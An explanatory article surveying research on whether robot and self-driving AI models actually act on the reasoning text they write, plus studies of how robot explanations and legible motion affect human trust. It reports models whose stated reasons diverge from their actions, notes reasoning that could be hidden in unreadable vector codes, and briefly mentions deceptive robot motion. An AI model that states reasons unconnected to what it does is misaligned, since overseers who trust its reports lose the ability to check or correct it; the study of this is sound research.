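Writing this text by hand for 2.5 million recorded moments was impractical, so the researchers generated it with other programs. One described the scene and another located the objects. A third used the robot's records to work out which way its hand moved over the next four time steps, and chose one of 729 set phrases to describe the movement. Gemini 1.0, a language model, received the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases, and wrote the plan, the current step and a short reason for each. The process took seven days.

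Gemini generated reasons to fit the direction in which the arm had already moved, so the training text consists of rationalizations. The data does not include the operators' actual reasons. When the robot runs, it writes the text before it moves, but the training does not guarantee that the movement depends on the text.

In real-world tests with unfamiliar objects, instructions and arrangements, the training raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 66% with the usual camera position and from 30% to 64% with a new one. A version that wrote only about the steps of the task reached 48% with both camera positions, so writing about the scene and the hand also helped.

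People could also correct the robot through its written reasoning. On the hardest tasks, a person could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. This raised the success rate from 32% to 80%. Similar remarks helped less when added to the instructions of two models without written reasoning.

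In one failure, the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, and its text showed that it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warned that reading the text is not a foolproof check, because the model could write one plan and carry out another, but they found that text and action often matched in practice.

### Why writing helps

A robot that does better after learning to write out its reasons might be using what it writes, or it might have learned something useful while practising. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities by comparing several versions of the same policy. One version learned with the text but sometimes had to predict the movement without it, so the researchers could switch the writing off when the robot ran. Another was trained first to write and then to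 move, and also ran without text. A third got meaningless extra tokens, which gave it more computation but no information.

On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tabletop tasks, the version with its writing switched off succeeded about 90% of the time, roughly as often as the version that wrote before every movement. The meaningless tokens did not help. On a physical robot, the version that wrote out its full reasoning still did best, but both versions that had learned from text and ran without writing any beat the ordinary policy.

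Much of the gain therefore comes from what the network learns about scenes while learning to describe them. A higher success rate does not show that the robot acts on its text, since most of the improvement can remain without any text.

Builders have kept the text anyway, partly because people can read it. Three of these models have since become test cases. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, writes a new paragraph before each set of ten movements. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, writes a sentence such as "stop for the stop sign ahead" and then outputs a path. The third is G0.5, from the robot maker Galaxea, whose written plans were described in the first section.

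### Two definitions of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches the process that produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from reasoning that improves performance, which the paper calls functional reasoning, and defines faithfulness in two ways.

Their driving model writes a scene description *z*₁, a reason *z*₂ and a decision *z*₃, such as "yield" and "keep lane", before it outputs a path *a*. Let *o* be what the cameras show. In the strictest case, the model computes each step only from the one before:

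$$P(a,z\mid o)=P(z_1\mid o)\,P(z_2\mid z_1)\,P(z_3\mid z_2)\,P(a\mid z_3)$$

The model is *mechanistically faithful* if overwriting any step changes the path in exactly the way this chain predicts. Suppose somebody replaces the model's reason with a different one, *r*. The probability of each path *a* must then be

$$\sum_{d} P(z_3=d\mid z_2=r)\;P(a\mid z_3=d)$$

The sum covers every decision *d* that the model could make. It does not contain *o*, so the camera image can no longer affect the path after the replacement. Likewise, if somebody changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right.

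Taken literally, this demand is too strict for a working vehicle. "Keep lane" does not specify how sharply the road bends, so the car needs the camera to steer. A more realistic demand is that the car choose its manoeuvre based on the text, though it may take the details from the image.

*Behavioural faithfulness* requires no intervention. It asks whether five pairs agree, and the delivery robot at the mailroom doorway could pass as follows:

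| Pair | At the doorway |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The door is ajar, and the robot writes that it is ajar |
| Scene description and reason | An open door is grounds for "someone may come out" |
| Reason and decision | The robot decides to slow down |
| Decision and movement | Its speed falls |
| Reason and movement | Its speed falls before the doorway, where a person could appear |

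Each pair scores 1 if its two parts agree and 0 if they do not. The overall score is the product of the five pair scores, so a single conflict makes it 0.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model always passes. If a robot writes "slow down" and speeds up, something other than those words must have set its speed. The proof assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one before, and bad perception can break that assumption. If the delivery robot mistakes a coat stand for a person, it may write that a person is there and stop for that reason. The robot then fails the first pair because its description is false, even though its text accurately reports why it stopped. Failures in the two pairs that involve movement are therefore better evidence of unfaithfulness than a failure in the first.

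Passing does not prove that the robot's written reasons are faithful. Suppose the robot has learned to slow down at the metal strip on the threshold, and has separately learned to write sensible remarks about doors. All five pairs would agree, and its log would look the same as the log of a robot that slows down because of what it wrote. To tell the two robots apart, someone has to change "slow down" to "keep going" in the written text and see which robot still slows down.

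### Better driving without better reasons

Alpamayo's developers first trained it to imitate annotated demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for good results. Foutter and colleagues tested whether the second stage had improved the model's reasoning along with its driving. They ran the versions from before and after that stage on the same 200 driving scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the one a human driver took.

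The link between better explanations and better driving was weak. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where the later model also gave the better explanation, but it also improved where both explanations were equally wrong about the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the earlier model's explanation. Better driving is therefore not good evidence of better reasons. Nobody changed the text in this comparison, so it does not show that the text had no effect on the paths.

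The researchers then trained their own planner to be consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the five pairs for consistency in about 40,000 examples, some of which contained deliberate contradictions. On a sample of 100, its judgements matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers used these labels to train a smaller model as a critic, called Pinocchio. It was right about 87% of the time on new examples, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the planner for an accurate path and for text that the critic judged consistent.

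The planner was trained on American roads and tested on German ones, where all five pairs agreed in 61.4% of its outputs. The share was 57.5% for a planner whose reward compared its reasoning with reference reasoning, and 43.4% for one rewarded only for an accurate path. The paper reports these differences, which are in percentage points, as gains of 4% and 18%. The new planner's path error was about 4% higher than that of the planner trained only for accuracy.

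Gemini also graded this test, so the planner may partly have learned what Gemini rates as consistent. That planner did best on the two pairs that involve movement, but the planner trained with reference reasoning did better on the two that involve the scene description.

In the last test, the researchers changed the scene instead of the text. They used Gemini to edit a fire, an oncoming car or a falling cyclist into 66 street scenes, then checked whether each planner changed both its reasoning and its path for the right reason. The new planner did so in about five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in about three (4.6%), which is the reported 1.6-fold improvement.

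The new planner's path responded suitably to the hazard in 31.8% of the scenes, or about 21 of them, but in most of those the planner didn't give a matching reason. Other planners gave a suitable reason but didn't act on it. With a cyclist in the road, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing, and the planner trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

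### The plan and the arm in G0.5

If words control movement in any robot, they should do so in G0.5, because it produces words and movements in one stream with the same vocabulary and weights. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk changed the plan, the instruction and the network's memory separately to find out which of them the arm follows.

After the plan, G0.5 produces a token that selects an arm, then tokens that encode the arm's movement. The researchers took one recorded observation from each of 120 tasks and kept the 75 in which the instruction named one hand and the model selected one arm. In 35 of these, exactly one arm made a substantial reaching movement, and it was always the arm the instruction named. The researchers counted an intervention as redirecting the reach if only the other arm then reached.

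They first used the Jacobian lens, which reads activations as the words a model is disposed to produce. They edited the activations to swap the lens's readings for "left" and "right". As the first section reported, this switched the side in 45 of the 51 plans that named one, but redirected none of the 35 reaches. It stopped 11 of them, and doubling the strength of the edit stopped 18. In 17 of the 35 cases, the edit had switched the side named in the plan. The original arm still reached in eight of these, and neither arm reached in the other nine.

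They also wrote the opposite side directly into the output and replaced parts of the network's memory of the instruction. G0.5 has two kinds of memory. Its six attention layers can look back at each earlier word separately, while its 18 recurrent layers compress everything so far into a running summary. The researchers copied each kind from a run in which the instruction named the other hand:

| What the researchers changed | Reaches that moved to the other arm, out of 35 |
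|---|---|
| Activations for "left" and "right" | 0 |
| The side named in the plan | 2 |
| The plan and the arm tokens | 3 |
| Plan, arm tokens and attention memory | 6 |
| Plan, arm tokens and recurrent memory | 21 |
| The instruction itself, with nothing else forced | 10 |

The recurrent memory had by far the largest effect. Some of that effect came from removing the old instruction, because the memory of a neutral instruction asking for the "free" or "bare" hand also redirected 10 or 12 reaches. The researchers separately copied the output of individual layers between runs and found a similar division. One attention layer accounted for 44% of the change in the plan's words and none of the change in the movement, while the recurrent layers together reproduced the whole change in the movement.

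The table also shows that G0.5 is hard to redirect by any means. Even changing the instruction, as a user would, redirected only 10 of the 35 reaches. The lens edit redirected none, which is significantly fewer, but this is a smaller failure than it would be in a robot that reliably followed instructions.

Palnitkar and Kurdydyk compared G0.5 with Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a language model with the same architecture but no robot training. G0.5 probably started from this model. They gave the Qwen model a text task in which it moved a marker along numbered squares. It wrote a plan, such as "move the marker left", then a sign for the direction and a row of digits for the marker's positions. When they forced the plan to name the wrong direction, the digits followed the plan in 192 of 200 cases (96%). G0.5's arm followed a forced plan in 6% of cases.

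Writing a plan and an action in one stream therefore does not by itself separate them. Robot training may have separated them, or moving an arm may differ from moving a marker. Giving G0.5 the marker task would be a way to check, but its network could no longer do that task.

Besides the small sample, a further limit is that the researchers chose their statistical comparisons after exploring the same data.

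G0.5's plans are still useful to a reader. In a separate set of 221 public demonstrations, the plan never named a different arm from the one G0.5 chose when the researchers left the instruction unchanged. The plan and the choice of arm both normally follow from the instruction, so a porter who reads "with the right gripper" can expect the right arm to move. But the porter would be wrong to expect that correcting the plan would stop that arm.

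### When changing the text changes the movement

In other experiments, edited reasoning does redirect a robot. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene. The camera image fits all ten goals, so only words can tell the robot which one to pursue. The researchers swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both. "Turn on the stove", for example, became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials of each combination:

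| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The robot's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | What the robot writes from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | What the robot writes from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the reasoning. Correct reasoning raised success by 48 percentage points and improved it on all ten tasks. Only the reasoning still named the original goal, so the robot must have used it. Before the test, the researchers had predicted in writing that correct reasoning would leave success 5 to 15 points below the normal level, but it was 38 points below.

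In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and found almost no benefit from correcting its text. They built a monitor that reads the reasoning as the robot writes it, predicts whether it will be correct, and steers the wording if it predicts an error. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69% to 90%, but the success rate over 1,509 simulated trials went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

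They then replaced the text entirely, with 100 trials for each version. The robot succeeded in 86 trials with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning at all. When they reversed the stated action, for instance from "grasp" to "release", it also succeeded in 91. In ordinary runs, after the robot had written that it would let go, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

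The two studies differ in what the robot could rely on besides its written reasoning. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the network could get the goal from the instruction and the state of the gripper from its cameras, and the written reasoning added little. Trinh and colleagues removed the goal from every source except the written reasoning. They also found that renaming objects in the reasoning lowered performance by 19 points in an earlier run of the test where language alone set the goal, but by only 3 to 6 points in three other groups of tasks. The average over the four groups is about 8 points, which is compatible with Karnik and colleagues' replacement test because that test could not rule out effects of up to about 10 points.

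The same argument explains part of the contrast with G0.5, whose original instruction remained in memory when the researchers changed its plan. Many of the renamed instructions in Trinh and colleagues' test asked for something that was not in the scene, so they may have competed only weakly with the correct reasoning. An instruction to use the right hand, by contrast, can always compete with a plan to use the left. Five trials that Trinh and colleagues examined closely support this explanation. In these trials, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the altered reasoning named a different object. The robot went for the wrong object in the two trials where that object was on the table, and did the task correctly in the three where it was not.

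The models may also differ. Karnik and colleagues used their monitor on Alpamayo 1.5 too, where it raised the share of correct reasoning from 76% to 90%. In one scene, the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow, but it had written that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. With corrected text, the car slowed towards the stop line.

The researchers looked separately at the 300 of the 888 simulated clips in which the uncorrected car strayed furthest from the recorded path. With correction, the collision rate in these clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The car wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and its average excess speed fell from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second. Across all 888 clips, however, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could have been due to chance. The paper's percentages imply that collisions in the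 588 easier clips rose slightly, from 98 to 104. The evidence that Alpamayo acts on its text is therefore better than the evidence that correcting the text makes it safer overall.

To find out whether people can steer a robot by editing its reasoning, a builder has to test that robot with a written plan that conflicts with its instructions, when it is physically able to follow either. For the delivery robot, the builder would tell it to go to room 14, change its written plan to room 12, and watch where it goes. If the instruction and the plan both named room 14, the robot could pass the test without ever using its plan.

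### Reasoning in vectors

Writing out reasons slows a robot down. OpenVLA produces 7 tokens for each movement, and Zawalski and colleagues' version produced 350. Chen and colleagues measured 1 to 1.2 decisions per second with written reasoning and more than 3.5 without it. At walking speed, about 1.4 metres per second, the delivery robot would travel more than a metre between decisions instead of 40 centimetres. Keeping the same plan for several steps helps a little, and gave Zawalski and colleagues a 24% speed-up. Karnik and colleagues' monitor checks the words as Alpamayo writes them, which added about 81% to the computing time.

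In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) raise a different objection to text, that it is too coarse. A step such as "put the bowl on the plate" covers many movements and gives little detail about the one the robot should make now. Words are also poorly suited to describing the exact angle of a grip. Their model instead reasons in continuous vectors, lists of numbers that it never turns into words.

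Before it moves, the model produces at most two of these vectors, which the paper calls thoughts. An encoder compresses each one into a code of 128 numbers, and a decoder expands the code again for the part of the network that outputs the next 16 movements. During training, a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, must also decode the codes and predict the right movements from them. The training minimises

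$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}}$$

The first term is the error in the model's own movements. The middle term keeps the codes decodable and spreads them out in a standard pattern. The last term is the error in the second copy's movements, and is meant to discourage a shorthand that only the model that produced it could use.

On two physical robots, average success on the parts of each task was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5, the policy the researchers built on. In simulation, the largest gains came when the researchers moved the objects or changed the goal, cases where a robot cannot repeat a memorised movement.

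Replacing more than 300 extra tokens with two vectors should save most of the time that writing takes. Wu and colleagues ran one of their robots at ten decisions per second, but they used different hardware and a different model from Chen and colleagues, so comparing the two speeds does not show how much time the vectors save. A policy that learns from text and then runs without it, like Chen and colleagues', also avoids the delay, but neither method gives the porter anything to read.

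Wu and colleagues plotted the vectors as points on a plane. When the robot had to pick up green socks, the points followed one path if the socks lay on the left and another if they lay on the right. Halfway through one run, somebody threw the socks from left to right, and the points moved from the first path towards the second. In another test, people threw various objects into view. The points stayed in one place until the green socks appeared, and then jumped.

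An engineer can interpret these plots only by comparing them with runs in which the position of the socks is known, so a point in a new region has no label. Engineers could train a probe on the vectors, or train a program to describe them in words, but they would have to check the translation as they would for any other activation. The second copy's success does not show that the translation is correct, because two copies of a network can share a code that people cannot understand.

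The vectors may not be faithful either. The part of the model that produces the movements also receives the camera image and the instruction, so it could in principle bypass the vectors, as G0.5's arm bypassed the plan. An engineer could test for this without translating the vectors, by recording them from a run with the socks on the left, inserting them into a run with the socks on the right, and seeing which way the arm goes.

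## What explanations and readable movement do for people

An explanation can be faithful and still be of no use to the person who hears it. It can also please people without telling them anything about the robot, as the rationalizations in the Frogger experiment did. Besides satisfaction, an explanation can have several effects on a listener, and each needs its own test:

| Effect on the listener | A way to test it |
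|---|---|
| Understanding: knowing how the robot reaches its decisions | Ask which sensor caused a mistake |
| Prediction: knowing what the robot will do | Stop a video and ask for the next action |
| Trust: relying on the robot, or being willing to | Ask for a rating, or count how often the listener follows its advice |
| Justified trust: relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong | Compare the advice the listener follows with the advice that was correct |

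Suppose the delivery robot that slows down for metal strips on thresholds says each time, "I'm slowing down to keep everyone safe." After a week, a porter raises their rating of the robot from 4 to 6 out of 7. The porter then predicts what it will do at ten doorways in another building, five of which have a strip, and gets five right, no better than chance. The explanation raised the porter's trust without improving their predictions, because the purpose it gives applies equally to every doorway. The extra trust is also dangerous at any doorway without a strip. Saying "I slow down at metal strips" might lower the rating, but it would make the porter's predictions nearly perfect.

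### A scouting robot that stated its confidence

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), people searched a simulated town with a robot scout. Each mission covered eight buildings. The robot scanned a building for chemical weapons and gunmen and reported whether it was safe, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Using the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to start the town again.

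One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes reported that a dangerous building was safe. Both robots calculated with a belief state, and a program put parts of the calculation into sentences. Some participants heard only the verdict. Others also heard the robot's confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had each picked up. The researchers analysed data from 140 people, each of whom did three missions with one version:

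| | Faulty robot, verdict only | Faulty robot, with confidence | Faulty robot, with sensor readings | Perfect robot, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.39 |
| Feeling of understanding it (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 5.82 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 93.4% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% | 93.4% |
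| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 77.4% |

Explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures with the perfect robot, but they raised trust in the faulty robot almost to the level of the perfect one. Among people who heard a confidence figure, the two robots scored 6.15 and 6.18.

The participants' decisions suggest that the explanations made their trust better justified rather than excessive, even though the trust rating alone could not distinguish a faulty robot from a perfect one. People did not follow the faulty robot significantly more often when it explained itself, but they became better at choosing when to follow it. The robot was wrong in 16.7% of cases, so the averages in the table allow a rough estimate. With the verdict alone, people followed about 78% of its correct recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones. With the confidence figure, they followed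 about 96% of the correct ones and 28% of the wrong ones.

The confidence figure helped because it fell when the robot was wrong. If the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its verdict. A robot with only the faulty camera would have had no conflicting evidence and could have announced a wrong verdict with high confidence.

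The ratings of understanding are harder to interpret because they must partly reflect how well things went. Neither robot in the verdict-only groups explained anything, yet people felt that they understood the perfect robot much better than the faulty one (5.82 against 3.66). Nobody tested whether the participants knew how the robot worked, and those who heard only a confidence figure could not have learned that the camera was broken. Wang and colleagues found it concerning that these people still felt they understood the robot's decisions. They could use the figure to decide when to put on the gear, but it would not have helped them repair the robot.

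### Excessive trust

An explanation can make people trust a machine more without helping them tell good advice from bad. Wang and colleagues contrast their experiment with earlier work by Mary Dzindolet's group, in which people learned beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes and then trusted it more, even though it was unreliable. The explanation worked roughly as an excuse for the mistakes, since it did not help people identify which answers were wrong.

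Excessive trust can also go undetected in ratings. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot while doing a task of their own, and measured trust by how they divided their attention. In the first trials, people who had received an explanation of the robot's behaviour concentrated more on their own task, at the risk of neglecting the robot. After several trials, people with and without an explanation trusted the robot equally. Their survey answers did not reflect these changes.

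A designer who relied on the survey would have missed the period when people most needed to watch the robot. The effect fades, which is reassuring for a robot that people see every day, because their experience eventually outweighs what the robot told them. But a hospital visitor who meets a delivery robot once can judge it only by its explanation.

### Opening a medicine bottle

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports a mismatch between trust and prediction in the opposite direction. The researchers built a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. It learned two ways of choosing its next action from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove that measured the force of their grip. A symbolic planner used a grammar of action sequences, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, and a neural network, the haptic model, used the forces on the gripper.

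The researchers then showed 150 people, in five equal groups, videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. Three others also saw live displays of the planner's steps, the forces, or both. The last group got a short written summary at the end, for example that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

Everybody rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to open a bottle. They then watched a new run with no explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. "Yes" in the table means a statistically significant improvement over the group that saw only the videos:

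| Explanation | Higher trust | Better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's steps, live | Yes | Yes |
| Forces on the gripper, live | No | No |
| Both live displays | Yes | Yes |
| Written summary afterwards | No | Yes |

People who read the written summary learned enough to predict the robot better, but they did not trust it more. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust because they reason that people trust a machine more if they can anticipate it. Their results from the summary are evidence against combining the two measures.

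The experiment also does not show that text is worse than a display. The summary arrived after the run, while the displays changed with each movement, so either the format or the timing could explain the difference in trust. The summary group's predictions did not differ significantly from those of the display groups.

The displays that raised trust are also a poor guide to which component made the robot successful. In 31 attempts at each of five bottles, the robot did best when it combined the planner with the haptic model, so an engineer who kept only the component that people found convincing would have a worse robot. Overall, neither component was significantly better than the other on its own. On the hardest of the three training bottles, whose cap has to be pinched in the right places, the haptic model did better than the planner, yet showing people its forces did not raise their trust.

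These results do not show which group's trust was justified. Every group saw one success and one failure, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with the robot's actual success rate.

### How much to say, and when

A robot's designers also have to choose how many reasons the robot should give and in how much detail. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, studied this with 21 people who worked with autonomous underwater vehicles. Each watched three recorded missions in which an operator typed questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" into a chat window.

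The answers came from a decision tree that the researchers built by having an expert comment aloud on recorded missions. This method works for any vehicle, regardless of its control software, but the reasons are the expert's interpretation, and how faithful they are depends on how well informed the expert is. For example, one explanation for the vehicle spiralling up was that it was getting a satellite position fix. A more detailed version added that it did this at the start of a survey to improve the data.

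Seven people saw each style of answer. They rated from 1 to 7 how far the answers had improved their understanding, and filled in a separate questionnaire on trust:

| Style of answer | Understanding of how the vehicles work | Understanding of what they were doing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68.4% |
| Several reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 76.7% |
| Several reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72.0% |

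Several brief reasons gave significantly higher ratings of understanding than either of the other styles. The differences in trust were not significant.

In one mission, giving people only one reason caused trouble because the most probable cause changed as more data came in. People who had heard one reason then heard another that seemed to contradict it, while those who had heard several already knew about the alternative. The delivery robot could avoid this problem by saying, "I've stopped because the door may be shut or someone may be behind it."

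These are small groups of specialists, who rated their own prior knowledge at more than 6 out of 7 and probably found the extra detail redundant. Newcomers may need it: Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Todd Kulesza's group in which explanations that were both complete and detailed worked best for untrained users of a music recommender. The ratings are also the participants' own opinions, and the scouting experiment gives reason to distrust such opinions. The ranking might also change with longer use, since the specialists who got one detailed reason ended the third mission with the highest rating for how the vehicles work.

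The timing of an explanation also affects how people judge a robot. LeMasurier (2024) compared a robot that explained failures after they happened with one that predicted problems and explained them in advance. People rated the second robot as more intelligent and trustworthy, and its explanations as clearer and more timely. An early warning can also help people prevent a failure. For example, a porter who hears "that box will block my way" can move the box before the robot gets stuck.

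### Movement that reveals a goal

Words take time to hear, and a porter carrying a tray may not be listening. A robot can also show where it is going by how it moves. Working at first with Kenton Lee, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one:

- *Predictable* movement matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal.
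- *Legible* movement lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

They compare this to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual quick handwriting, which is what anyone who knows them would expect, but they write more carefully when somebody else has to read the note.

Suppose a robot is about to pick up the right-hand one of two cups. The cups stand 10 cm apart and 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, which starts midway between them. The predictable movement is a straight line to the cup, but the first part of that line is close to the path to the other cup. If the hand swings out to the right first, a person watching can tell much sooner which cup it is reaching for.

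To score this, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects efficient movement and judges each goal by how efficiently the hand has been approaching it. Let *S* be the starting point, *Q* the hand's present position, and *V_G*(*x*) the lowest cost of getting from point *x* to goal *G*. The observer's probability for *G* is then

$$P(G\mid S\to Q)=\frac{e^{V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'}e^{V_{G'}(S)-V_{G'}(Q)}\,P(G')}$$

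where *P*(*G*) is the probability before the hand moves. If cost is simply distance, the exponent is the number of centimetres by which the hand has come closer to that goal.

The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal *G*\* over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility}=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid S\to \xi(t))\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

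Here ξ(*t*) is the hand's position at time *t*, and *T* is its arrival time. The weight *T* − *t* falls steadily to zero, because an observer gains little from identifying the goal when the hand is already there.

For the two cups, suppose the curved path takes the hand 6, 8 and 7 cm to the right of the centre line at the one-quarter, halfway and three-quarter points. If both cups are equally likely at the start, the observer's probability for the right-hand cup develops as follows:

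| Part of the reach completed | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Half | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Three quarters | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Weighting these rows 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives legibility scores of about 0.63 for the straight path and 0.76 for the curved one. The detour adds less than 2 cm to the reach. Exaggeration is a standard technique in animation, but here it results from maximising the score, without an explicit instruction to exaggerate.

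### Whether people read the movement

Dragan and Srinivasa tested such paths in an online experiment with 432 people. The videos showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They earned more points for answering correctly sooner and none for a wrong answer. They averaged 6.75 points on legible paths and 5.73 on predictable ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The effect was statistically significant but small.

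Other participants imagined how the reach would go and then rated how well the video matched. On average, they rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. The exception was HERB, whose curved path matched expectations at least as well as its straight one. In a follow-up, five people described how they expected HERB to reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. A robot can predict an observer's inferences only with an accurate model of what that observer considers efficient, and people disagree about what is efficient for an unfamiliar machine.

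Another flaw in the score is that, with two goals, a program can keep raising it by making the path swing wider, long after a person would have stopped understanding the movement. The researchers therefore limited how inefficient the path could be, and showed 320 people a dot moving along paths with different limits. Legibility improved as the limit rose to a moderate level and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people judged the first half of a path. They were less confident about the goal when the path swung widest than when it swung moderately, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

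These experiments used slow videos of simple scenes. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports a test in which people worked with a physical robot. Predictable and legible movement improved their performance, made the work more fluent, and increased trust and comfort.

Some scenes limit how legibly a robot can move. With three cups in a row, the most legible way to reach for the middle one is straight ahead, because a swing to either side would suggest that the robot is reaching for another cup. Near an obstacle, the most legible path may pass closer to the obstacle than people expect.

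Movement also conveys much less than a sentence. The delivery robot can steer early towards the left-hand door to show the porter which door it will use, but this can't show that it chose that door because the other is locked, or that it is only 75% sure its chosen door is open. However, a porter who watches the movement does not depend on words that may have no connection to what the wheels do, as G0.5's plans had little connection to what its arm did. Movement can still mislead the porter. Dragan also applied the mathematics of legibility to deception, where a robot moves so that an observer infers the wrong goal.

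### What makers have to disclose or record

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard, sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. At one of the levels for users, a robot must be able to explain its most recent action on request. The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is binding, but its main provisions apply only from 20 January 2027, as Murphy (2026) notes in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. As adopted in 2023, it covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with some autonomy. Where relevant, these machines have to tell their operators, in a comprehensible way, what they are going to do and why. Under the regulation, they can respond to people through gestures and body movement as well as words. Their makers must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that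 a national authority can check that the machine complies. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into this regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026) write in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the European Commission has until August 2028 to transfer these requirements. They also describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to react to a person and leaves the driver with neither an explanation nor a record of the cause. The 2023 recording rule might not help that driver, because it provides the data to authorities and not to the people who work with the machine.
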